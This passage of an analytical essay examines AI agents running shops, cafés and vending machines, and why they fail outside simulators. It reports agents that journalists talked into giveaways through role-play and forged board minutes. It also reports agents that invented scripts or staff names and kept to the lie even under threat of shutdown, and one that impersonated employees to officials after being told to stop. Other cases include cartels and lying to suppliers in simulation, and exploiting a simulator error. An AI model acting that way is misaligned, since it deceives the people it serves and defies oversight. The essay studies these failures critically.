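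A human shopkeeper who orders too many gloves will probably remember the mistake without writing it down. A language model does not form memories this way. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Running the model does not change these numbers, so after a year in charge of a shop it has the same weights it started with, and everything it has learned about the shop is in its context window or its files.

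In principle, a company could continue training the model on the shop's history, but credit assignment would again be difficult. A single shop also produces little data about any one kind of event. Luna, for example, had only one dismissal to learn from. Training on new material can also damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so a model trained on Andon Market's history might become worse at arithmetic or at refusing a scam.

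Training a separate version of the model for each shop also poses practical problems. A provider normally serves the same weights to many customers. Each shop's version would need its own storage and safety tests, and it would have to be retrained whenever the shop changed its rules, whereas changing a written policy takes one edit to a file.

Shops also replace their models. Andon Labs switched the model behind Luna at least twice between April and August. Each new model could read the files its predecessors had left, but would not have inherited any learning stored in their weights. Written notes therefore have an advantage for a business that wants to upgrade every few months.

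### Continual learning or better notes

Continual learning means that a system keeps improving from experience after its initial training, without losing what it already knew. Some people, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, consider it the main thing that AI agents lack. In his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became. Patel argues that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from small failures. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

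Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, took a similar view on Patel's podcast in October 2025. He listed continual learning among the abilities agents would need to work like employees, and expected solving the remaining problems to take about a decade. Karpathy compared the context window to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago. People seem to turn the day's experiences into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and he saw no equivalent step in language models.

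The opposing view is that longer contexts and better notes will be enough, or nearly enough. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued in interviews that a long enough context could replace much of this learning. Platformer's *replacing casey with claude* describes how a writer at the technology newsletter tried to approximate continual learning by adding feedback such as "be more concrete" to a bot's instructions. The bot came closer to the newsletter's judgement than it had six months earlier, and the editor accepted its first pitch, but it broke down halfway through writing the story. This is only an anecdote, and the writer's other changes to the bot may explain some of the improvement.

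The failures in the shops mostly support the second view. Luna's attendance policy and Mona's past orders were plain text, and both agents could have used them if they had had the text available at the right time. Noticing that a café already has gloves doesn't require the kind of skill a saxophonist needs.

Longer contexts alone probably won't be enough. At the rate assumed above, a million-token window would last four to eight months, less than a quarter of Andon Market's three-year lease. And unless the newest models have overcome the weaknesses that Du and colleagues measured, an agent would use all that text less well than a short, relevant selection.

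Patel's argument is stronger for knowledge that people find hard to put into words. An experienced barista can often guess from the weather and the street outside how many buns to stock for a Friday, but might write poor instructions for doing the same. Vending-Bench 2 offers some indirect evidence, because its best agents perform steadily over the year, while an observant shopkeeper should improve. Researchers could test this by having two agents start the benchmark afresh, one with notes from a completed year and one without. If the agent with notes earned much more, written notes would be capturing a good part of what experience can teach. If it earned about the same, either the notes would be missing something or there would be little to learn.

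Continual learning wouldn't fix every failure either, because an agent learns from the feedback it gets. During the weeks of lateness, Luna's forgiving replies caused no immediate trouble, and the worker had no reason to complain. A model that updated its weights on that feedback might have become more lenient.

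## Unforeseen events and physical limits

Even an agent with perfect memory can only remember what has already happened. When it moves from a simulator to a real shop, it will face some situations for the first time, and a result from reinforcement-learning theory gives an idea of how much these could hurt its performance.

### How a simulator's errors add up

Theorists call the result the simulation lemma. It applies to a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that doesn't change, and it compares what this policy earns in a simulator with what it earns in reality. Suppose both worlds start in the same state and pay the same reward, between zero and Rmax per step, for the same action in the same state. They differ only in what happens next. Whatever the state and action, the simulator's probabilities are within ε of the real ones in total variation, which means that no event is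 more than ε likelier in one world than in the other. Over H steps, the policy's expected total reward can then differ between the two worlds by up to about

ε × Rmax × H(H − 1) ÷ 2

The formula adds up the opportunities the two worlds have had to diverge before each reward. The first reward is the same in both. Before the second, the worlds have had one opportunity to diverge, so the expected rewards differ by at most ε × Rmax. Before the third, they have had two, so the difference is at most 2ε × Rmax. Over H rewards, the opportunities add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1), which equals H(H − 1) ÷ 2.

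The policy can earn at most H × Rmax, so the error is at most ε(H − 1) ÷ 2 of that maximum. If ε is 0.001, this limit is under 0.5% for 10 steps and about 18% for 365. A simulator that predicts ten days of trading almost perfectly could therefore be very inaccurate over a year.

This is only an upper bound, and the real difference can be much smaller. Suppose each step is a day and the simulator is perfect except that it has no power cuts, while the real shop has a 1-in-1,000 chance of one each day. That omission makes ε equal to 0.001. If each power cut spoils the food in the fridge and costs a week of sales, the real shop earns about 0.7% less over a year than the simulated one. If the first power cut closes the shop for good, it earns about 16% less on average, which is close to the bound. Omitting an event from the simulator therefore causes the largest error when the business can't recover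 from that event.

The lemma guarantees almost nothing for a café. If a simulator leaves out even one kind of event that happens about twice a year, the bound reaches 100% of the maximum and no longer rules anything out. Vending-Bench, for example, doesn't simulate staff, a kitchen or customers who want lunch.

### Tuning an agent to its simulator

Simulated scores become less trustworthy when developers use them to choose a policy. Suppose a developer compares ten pricing strategies that would each earn $5,000 a year in the real world, and the simulator's estimate for each one is off by a random error of typically about $1,000. The best-looking strategy will appear to earn about $6,500 on average. The developer who picks it will therefore earn about $1,500 less than predicted, on average, even though the simulator has no overall bias.

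In the worst case, the developer also picks the wrong policy. If the simulator's estimate for any policy can be off by 18% of the maximum, it may be that much too high for a poor policy and that much too low for the best one. The developer could then choose a policy that earns less than the best one by 36% of the maximum.

Training searches far more widely than a comparison of ten strategies, and it can find actions that the designers never thought to test. Designers are likely to check that a simulated shop behaves sensibly when cola costs $2 or $3, but less likely to check what happens when the shop ignores every complaint, so the simulator may be least accurate in that case. If an error in the simulator favours the agent, training will push the agent towards exploiting it. An agent can also find such an error without being trained in the simulator, as Opus 5 may have done when it ignored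 refund requests.

This kind of tuning probably doesn't explain the losses in the real shops. Anthropic did not train a shopkeeping model for Project Vend, and Andon Labs ran its store and café on general-purpose models from other companies. No one has reported that those agents learned bad habits from a simulated shop. Many of their mistakes involved things that the simulators don't contain.

### A kitchen the agent had never seen

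An agent can make such a mistake because nobody gave it a fact, because it can't see something that would be obvious to a person in the room, or because it didn't check something it could have looked up or asked about. Clearer instructions supply missing facts and cameras help the agent see its surroundings, but neither helps much if the agent doesn't check.

Mona's order of 120 eggs involved more than one of these causes. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs because the café had no stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

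Anyone in the kitchen would have seen that there was no stove. Mona couldn't see the kitchen, but it could have asked the baristas on Slack before ordering. The mistake with the oven was different because Mona had the equipment details by then. High-speed ovens commonly heat food partly with microwaves. Gemini 3.1 Pro would almost certainly have answered correctly if asked directly whether whole eggs can explode in a microwave, but Mona didn't apply that fact to the oven.

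Perception had even less to do with the canned tomatoes. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling before the café could put them in sandwiches, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones. Knowing that canned tomatoes make a sandwich soggy doesn't require seeing a kitchen. Mona treated spoilage as the whole problem and chose a product that keeps for years. It later reduced pastry waste in a similar way, by no longer buying pastries. In both cases it improved the measure it focused on but made the food worse.

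Reports differ on the quantity of canned tomatoes. PYMNTS and Andon Labs both give 50 pounds, while the AFP interview in Nova News gives 15 kg (about 33 pounds). The staff may have got rid of some of the cans by the time AFP visited. The baristas put the tomatoes on a shelf that customers could see, along with 10 litres of cooking oil and other purchases that weren't needed for anything on the menu.

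Mona's first application for outdoor seating included a sketch it had generated without seeing the street outside. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. Mona couldn't see the street itself, but it could easily have worked around this by having a barista photograph the pavement with a phone, which would have taken a minute.

The mistake did the café little harm, but it took up some police time. Willison objects because the officials never agreed to take part in the experiment. He makes the same complaint about Mona's treatment of suppliers, who often received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" changing or cancelling an order. A real supplier may grow tired of such a customer. In a simulation, nobody spends time reading the emails, and the agent is charged for the correction only if the designers thought to include a charge.

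### Deadlines and opening hours

Mona had trouble ordering bread because bakeries stop taking orders at a fixed hour. According to PYMNTS, Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and then had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One of those deliveries came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off.

After the first missed deadline, Mona had probably learned when the wholesaler stopped taking orders, so missing information is unlikely to explain all five. How agents track time may explain more. In the original Vending-Bench, the clock moves only when the agent makes a tool call, so no deadline can pass while the agent does nothing, whereas a real bakery's deadline passes whether or not the agent is active. A language model cannot track time between calls. It can tell that it is four o'clock only if the harness supplies the time, and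 it can act at four o'clock only if something prompts it to.

The harness could therefore have partly caused the missed bread orders. Sending Mona an automatic message an hour before each deadline would be a simple way to test this. If Mona still ordered late, the problem would be in the model's planning.

Mona placed ten separate orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. The harness is a less convincing excuse here, because Mona could have avoided most of the fees by making a complete list before the first order.

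The agent Luna left a shift at Andon Market without staff around the time of its opening, though reports differ on the details. SFist, a local news site citing Business Insider, reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute. IBTimes UK says the problem occurred the day after the opening. bzh.life, citing Bloomberg, describes a milder mistake, in which Luna scheduled too few workers for the busy weekend hours and changed the schedule after talking to the team.

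The store opened on a Friday, and SFist says the gap fell on the weekend, so the first Saturday fits the first two accounts best. Luna may have written a rota and lost it, which would be another failure of memory, or it may have underestimated the crowd because it lacked information that no new shop has. In either case, checking the next day's rota every evening would have revealed an empty shift. An agent can't make this mistake in Vending-Bench because a vending machine needs no staff behind a counter.

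### Onions and shoplifters

Real shops also have to obey the law. In the second phase of Project Vend, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor its managing agent, Seymour Cash, identified the legal problem.

Seymour Cash proposed a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, a total of $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price had risen by then, the shop would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

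Little money was at stake. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range the agents had found, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. The legal mistake was easy to make, although Claudius could have searched the web for the act, and the models had probably come across it in training because it is a well-known oddity. The request resembled an ordinary bulk order, and someone who doesn't suspect that a law about onions exists has no reason to look for one. Most human shopkeepers would probably have missed it too, though they might have hesitated to bet on the price of a vegetable they didn't sell.

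Claudius mishandled a report of shoplifting. When an employee said that people were taking things from the fridge without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then offered to make the employee its security officer for $10 an hour. Another colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum.

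Claudius didn't know who the thieves were because it couldn't watch the fridge, but it could have looked up the minimum wage in seconds. Its instructions may not have covered the limits of its authority, since people who write instructions for a snack shop are unlikely to think of saying whether the agent may recruit guards.

A designer who has read about the thefts could easily add them to a simulator. They could also easily write a rule against betting on onions, but it would prevent only that kind of bet. Anthropic concluded that simulations have limits, and gave this as one reason for running a real shop.

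### The shopkeeper in a blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, during the first phase, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*.

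The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes record a meeting with security, which also never happened, where someone told it that, as a joke, it had been changed to believe it was a person. After explaining this to the staff, it went back to work.

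Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that Claudius had discovered some slightly deceptive features of the set-up, such as communicating through Slack when it had been told it was using email. A false instruction is worse than a missing fact, and this one may have made the agent more willing to believe that other things were not as they seemed. But this is a guess, and many agents have worked with inaccurate instructions without behaving this way.

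Whatever the trigger, it would have helped if Claudius had searched its messages for Sarah at the beginning and found nothing. Instead, it defended its first invention with more inventions. The Vending-Bench agent that closed its business and wrote to the FBI had already done something similar in a simulation, so this kind of breakdown does not require a real office.

Claudius recovered within about a day, which is quick compared with some of the simulated runs. But it did so by inventing a meeting, without finding out what had gone wrong. The date happened to provide a harmless explanation. On another day, Claudius might have taken longer to recover or invented a more damaging explanation.

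### Knowing what to ask

One question or one search could have prevented most of these mistakes, but it is hard for an agent to know what to check. A person who walks into the café learns within a few seconds that it has no stove, how big the storeroom is, and where the tables could go outside. Mona would have had to ask about each of these separately, along with hundreds of other things that turned out not to matter, and the baristas would soon have stopped answering.

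A rule to check only before spending money would be more practical. It would have caught the eggs and probably the tomatoes, but not the onion contract, unless the check included whether an unusual deal was legal.

The incidents also don't show how often the agents go wrong, because they are the mistakes that people found funny or alarming enough to write about. The accounts don't include how many of Mona's purchases were sensible. A controlled test with a fixed number of attempts is a better way to measure the error rate.

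### Butter-Bench

In October 2025, Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test in which language models control a small robot that delivers things to people. The researchers used a real robot because they did not trust simulations to predict the messiness of the real world. Robotics researchers have long called this problem the "reality gap", and the paper cites work on it from 1995.

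The robot was a TurtleBot 4, which is low and wheeled, with a camera, a laser scanner, a tray and a charging dock. Robotics companies often use a language model for planning and a second model to control the joints. The TurtleBot has no arms, and its software can map a building and avoid obstacles, so Sharrock and colleagues could test the planning by itself. The language model ran in the same kind of loop as the vending-machine agents. At each step it could drive, turn, wait, take a photo, look at the map, go to a point on it, return to the dock, or send a message on Slack.

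Six models attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or room layout in advance. The table shows the share of successful attempts, with the average of the six models in the middle column.

| What the robot had to do | Best model | Average of the models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
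| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has left their desk, and ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Across all six tasks, people scored 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Gemini ER 1.5, a Google model with extra training for robots, got 27%, Grok 4 got 23% and Llama 4 Maverick got 7%.

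With only five attempts per task, the difference between Gemini's 12 successes in 30 attempts and Opus's 11 is too small to show which was better. The human operators' lead is far too big to be luck, even though there were only three of them.

Mona's mistakes at the café could be explained by its not being there, but the people in this test also saw the room only through the robot's camera, as the models did. A person noticed that the desk was empty, while none of the models did in 30 attempts. Some of the models may have understood the pictures less well than a person would. Poor vision doesn't explain the failure to wait for a reply, though, and Grok 4 drove back to its dock six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived.

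People weren't perfect at waiting either. Their score is 67% in the paper's table but 50% in its discussion of limitations, and Sharrock and colleagues accept that the messaging system may have been awkward to use.

Some of the scores overstate or understate how well the models behaved. Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues put this down to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls, and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner by accident. In the butter task, Opus identified the right bag as a possible match and turned to get a better look, but it turned too far, lost its bearings and went home without answering. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although Mona should have sought a second look in the same way with the eggs.

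The full delivery was easier than it sounds because it didn't require everything in the other tasks. The person seems to have stayed in place, the 4-metre limit didn't apply, and the model could ask up to ten questions. That would explain how four models managed it in two of five attempts, even though none of them ever noticed a missing person.

Gemini ER 1.5 has extra training for robotics, but it did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Google doesn't say which version of Gemini 2.5 the robotics model came from, and its speed suggests it was the smaller one.

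In testing, one model tried to drive the wheeled robot down a flight of stairs. It avoided stairs after Sharrock and colleagues told it that it had wheels. They point out that nobody could list every such limit in advance for a more complicated machine. Even a model that had identified some stairs as a danger went over the edge when it drove closer to photograph them as a warning.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a breakdown like the one in Anthropic's office while controlling an earlier version of the robot. The battery was running low, the dock had stopped working, and the harness kept prompting the model to dock again. The model wrote pages of jokes about robot therapy, an exorcism and a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. When Claude Sonnet 4 failed to dock, it only used more capital letters and emojis.

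### Later robots

The models in Butter-Bench are now about a year behind. Newer ones do much better with robots, at least on other tests.

In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Two teams of Anthropic employees with no background in robotics had tried the same job in August 2025. On the four tasks that both teams completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the team with Claude's help took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Opus 4.7, working alone, averaged under 10 minutes over three trials.

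The model still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. The robot got behind the ball and knocked it in roughly the right direction, but with too little control to bring it back. The employees had also failed to write a program for this, although a more experienced researcher succeeded. After some practice, people could steer the robot by hand and correct each push when the ball rolled off course. So the model succeeded quickly at programming, where it got immediate feedback on whether the camera worked, but failed when the robot had to keep reacting to a moving object.

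OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has gone further. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a Stanford and Caltech project in which Astra directed a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot first explored the room and built a digital copy of it to remember where things were. It gathered bags of coffee, threw away spoiled milk, and found someone's pills in a drawer without being told where they were. When its hand missed an object, the robot tried another grip, and if that failed too, Astra made a new plan.

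Exploring first addresses the problem of the missing stove well because the agent doesn't have to guess which questions to ask. However, the researchers have demonstrated it on only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot's finger motors also overheat in long use, and the robot stands still while Astra processes.

The newspaper also reports results from RoboCurve, a non-profit organisation. Using two robot arms, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a trickier task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, so a small change in the job can still turn near-certain success into near-certain failure.

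These results come from different tasks than Butter-Bench's, so they don't update its 40% figure. None of them measures whether a robot notices that its customer has left the room.

### How much mess costs

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR tried to measure how untidy conditions affect AI performance across many tasks. It listed 16 "messiness" factors that it expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for AI. They include a new kind of situation, a limited resource that the agent can use up, real-time coordination, and a task that comes from a real workplace. METR gave each task in two of its collections one point for every factor that applied.

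Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1%. But the tasks were mostly tidy, with an average score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. A program could check the results of even the messiest tasks, but nobody can write a program to check whether Mona should have bought the tomatoes.

Running a café involves all four factors above, along with vague goals and slow feedback, so it might well score 12. If each point of messiness lowers the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, an agent's success rate on such a task would be about 71 points lower than on METR's average task, and nearly every agent would fail. If each point instead removes 8.1% of the remaining success rate, the rate would fall by about half. METR's tasks score no higher than 8, so
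 its data can't show which estimate is closer.

METR also found that agents had improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. Mess makes agents perform worse, but newer agents handle messy tasks better than older ones did. For tasks as messy as running a café, the evidence is still limited to a handful of businesses, whose customers, suppliers and staff account for much of the mess.

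## Customers, suppliers and staff

A simulated customer in the first Vending-Bench can respond to a higher cola price only by buying less. A real customer who thinks $3 is too much can ask for a discount, ask again the next day, claim that a manager has approved one, or tell a colleague what worked.

This makes even a small error rate a serious problem. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of the unreasonable requests it receives. If 70 people each make five independent requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. The others can then copy the request that worked, so the error rate rises above 1%. Customers can search for an agent's weaknesses much as training searches for a simulator's errors.

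Dissatisfied customers may also leave without giving the agent any useful information. The Stockholm café has a wall phone for giving feedback to its agent, Mona, but Kenh14 reports that Mona just kept repeating the opening hours. Some people who came for lunch and found no food said they would never come back. If nobody passes such comments on, the agent sees only a fall in sales.

### The discount codes in Anthropic's office

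Anthropic's employees started testing Claudius as soon as they could message it. They persuaded it to hand out discount codes, and other customers used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers worked there. Anthropic reports that Claudius praised the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

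A discount of this size can wipe out a shop's profit. If Claudius bought a drink for $3 and priced it at $4, the discount would bring the price down to $3. Almost every customer was entitled to the discount, so selling more of that drink would add little profit.

The tungsten cubes lost money even without such pressure, because Claudius hadn't checked their cost.

Claudius did refuse requests for harmful material. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free from a neighboring staff fridge.

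### One-dollar credits

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), people usually tried to fool each agent several times a day.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent first misread the request as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless, but after the customer corrected it, the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

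The same kind of promotion led an agent to accept an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders, so it avoided most of the loss.

At a customer's request, the agent also included a "trust" score and a "business" score for each customer in its messages. Andon Labs thought it gave far more weight to these scores than to profit. The second customer got 10 out of 10 on both while he was negotiating his $50,000. This looks like short-term optimisation of the wrong measure, since the agent saw the scores in every message, while profit would have shown up later.

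### How journalists emptied a vending machine

The late-2025 newsroom experiment shows which kinds of appeal worked. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a cabinet and fridge with no sensors or locks. Reporter Joanna Stern stocked it and logged its contents.

The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a few people could message it, and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. The newspaper then let nearly 70 journalists into the chat.

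One reporter used friendly persistence, drawing the agent over more than 140 messages into a role-play about being a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours in which everything would be free. Another journalist cited a company rule that didn't exist and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Others gave business reasons, and the agent agreed to buy a PlayStation for "marketing purposes", along with wine and a live fish. It gave all of them away.

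In this version, Stern had to approve purchases, but she was also taking part in the test, so her approval didn't protect the shop's money as an owner's would have. At one point the agent was more than $1,000 in debt. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, which may be why it reported a loss of hundreds of dollars in its headline.

The second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a supervising agent, held out for a while. The reporter who had led the role-play then forged a company charter and minutes of a board meeting, which suspended the supervisor's authority and all sales for profit. The agent told its supervisor that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and the supervisor told it to accept nothing without confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, the supervisor accepted the board's supposed decision anyway, and everything was free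 again.

Both agents had already identified the likely fraud but failed to keep acting on that judgement, so better fraud detection would not have been enough here.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals and rules because its context window filled up. That fits the first version, which became more generous as messages accumulated. But the number of people trying to persuade it grew at the same time, and either change could explain the result. Forgetting explains the false minutes less well, since the agents had just discussed their suspicions. The newspaper also reports that the model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic provides to ordinary users.

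Anthropic's own staff had succeeded with less effort. During a vote on a name for the new supervising agent, one employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Anthropic says Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was now chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

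### Suppliers, promoters and officials

Outsiders can take advantage of an agent without any of this effort. In the simulator, GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, but the supplier had gone out of business. Futurism also reports that the model paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks, which left little room for profit.

Mona has dealt with real outsiders. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, a brief summary of company announcements, reports that Mona accepted promotional offers and lost money on one event in return for exposure. By then the café had sold 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) worth of goods. Giving up some money for publicity can be sensible for a new café. To judge whether Mona was too easily persuaded, we would need to know how many proposals it turned down and whether the event brought in customers who returned.

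Mona also misled officials by writing to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that a person would get a faster answer. PYMNTS reports that after Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. It may have thought the objection applied only to the previous person's name, or the instruction may have left its context window. The officials had no way of knowing that the sender was an AI agent, and the employees hadn't agreed to have their names used.

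A customer can cause trouble for outsiders through the agent. After one person claimed to have a $1 million budget for new language-processing algorithms, a vending agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask about licensing some. A human reviewer stopped the email.

### Hiring and managing people

Agents have handled the formal steps of hiring fairly well. Fortune reports that Mona screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without help. Applicants generally want these steps to succeed, so the steps are easier for an agent than haggling with customers.

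Hiring at Andon Market went less smoothly. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna, the store's agent, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors, and that it also made false statements about what the store had done and surveilled employees. This source is an AI-generated summary in an incident database and gives few details, so it is weak evidence of how serious these problems were.

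Managing people after hiring them was harder. Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute requests that left nobody to open the store, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account. It also posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often messaged staff late at night and at weekends.

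Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop in the mornings, called Luna probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had. These workers made ordinary requests and were not trying to manipulate anyone, but an agent that always agrees can still leave a shop closed by accident.

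etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, says Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless employees paid attention to it themselves. Relying on employees is a weak safeguard because they may not know the law or may not want to correct the manager that sets their hours.

Luna's leniency probably explains little of the store's losses. The store took in about $20,000 in its first five months, or roughly $130 a day, so even ten unplanned closures would have cost only about $1,300 in sales. Running the model cost about $20,000, as much as the store's entire revenue. Reports disagree on the total loss: Entrepreneur puts it at $62,000 after four months, while etailment says just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left after five. One of them may have mistaken the balance for the loss, but closures can explain only a small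 part of the loss in either case.

### False statements made to please

Agents also made things up when people asked about their work. An agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it filled Amazon shopping carts with a special script, which didn't exist. When the employee pressed it, the agent named the script and listed its inputs. It didn't admit it had made the script up, even after he warned that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down.

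In another case, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson asked an agent to say who made sure its prices were fair. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, described a pricing team of four. When Petersson asked for their names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no names and should not fabricate real ones, but then gave him four invented names.

Andon Labs found that in practically all the deception by its vending agents, the agent invented something to satisfy the person asking. Unlike lying to a supplier about a competitor's price, this earns the shop nothing, but it can still cause problems if the person relies on it. In the newsroom, Stern found a colleague looking for cash beside the machine because the agent had said it left some there for her.

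### Is helpfulness to blame?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so ran the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs reached a similar view and called all its agents "very sycophantic". Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement, and an agent that agrees with its customers will sell to them too cheaply.

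The invented pricing team supports this explanation. So does Luna's approval of every day off, because nobody had deceived Luna. Helpfulness also plausibly explains why the agents gave in to the false board minutes after recognising the trick.

A tendency to please customers doesn't explain other mistakes. A model driven mainly by that tendency would surely have accepted the $100 offer for Irn-Bru, which suited both the customer and the shop. Nor does it please customers to charge $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25, as Luna did. These agents had trouble with pricing and following through even when being kind to the customer would also have been profitable.

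Weak verification explains the cubes and Mihir's election better than eagerness to please does, because Claudius hadn't looked up the cost or counted the votes. The remedy would also differ, since an agent that lacks a cost figure should improve as soon as it gets one, while an agent that is too eager to please might ignore a figure already on its screen.

Missing records may explain part of the discounting. In the first phase, Claudius had no customer database, and Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges. If Claudius could not see earlier discounts, each request would look like a small, isolated favour, and it would have trouble checking a customer's claim that a colleague had got the same deal. The return of the discount codes fits this explanation well, though an agent that remembered its decision to stop them could also have given in again. Forgetting can't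 explain the $50,000 credit, which the agent granted within one short conversation.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible could counteract the effect of constant customer requests. This suggests that the agents could often judge a deal correctly but didn't consider profit while talking to a customer, and that instructions could reduce their tendency to please.

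The harsh conduct in Vending-Bench is harder to explain if helpfulness is a fixed trait. Claude models formed cartels and lied to suppliers in the simulator, and Opus 5 ignored refund requests and broke truces. Fable 5 appeared in both the simulator and the San Francisco store in 2026. In the simulator, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, while in the store it recorded a 91-minute late arrival as no issue. Newer models might be less eager to please than the ones in the 2025 shops, but that would not by itself explain why the same model acted differently in the two settings.

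So the situation matters a great deal. Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that only its bank balance counts, and its customers don't hold 140-message conversations with it. The agent may also suspect that no real person will suffer. Luna dealt every day with the same named people, who thanked it and explained their problems. Customers and employees are also in different positions, so the two Fable 5 cases aren't cleanly comparable. A better test would give one model the same instructions in both settings and have real people play the simulated customers.

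Petersson welcomes Luna's kindness to its staff but, according to etailment, also notes that more ruthless models made more profit in tests. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM*, a podcast summary, reports that Opus 4.7 made more money than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, partly through "ruthless" tactics that GPT-5.5 did not use. When agents competed directly, however, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without deception, according to Distill Intelligence. An agent can therefore refuse a bad deal without cheating anyone.

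Nobody has published an experiment that separates the three explanations in a real shop. Such an experiment would need several copies of the same agent, including one with complete customer records, one that had to confirm every claim of authority, and one that was regularly reminded to make a profit. If complete records alone stopped most of the giveaways, helpfulness would matter less than Anthropic suspects.

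### Doing the same job eight times

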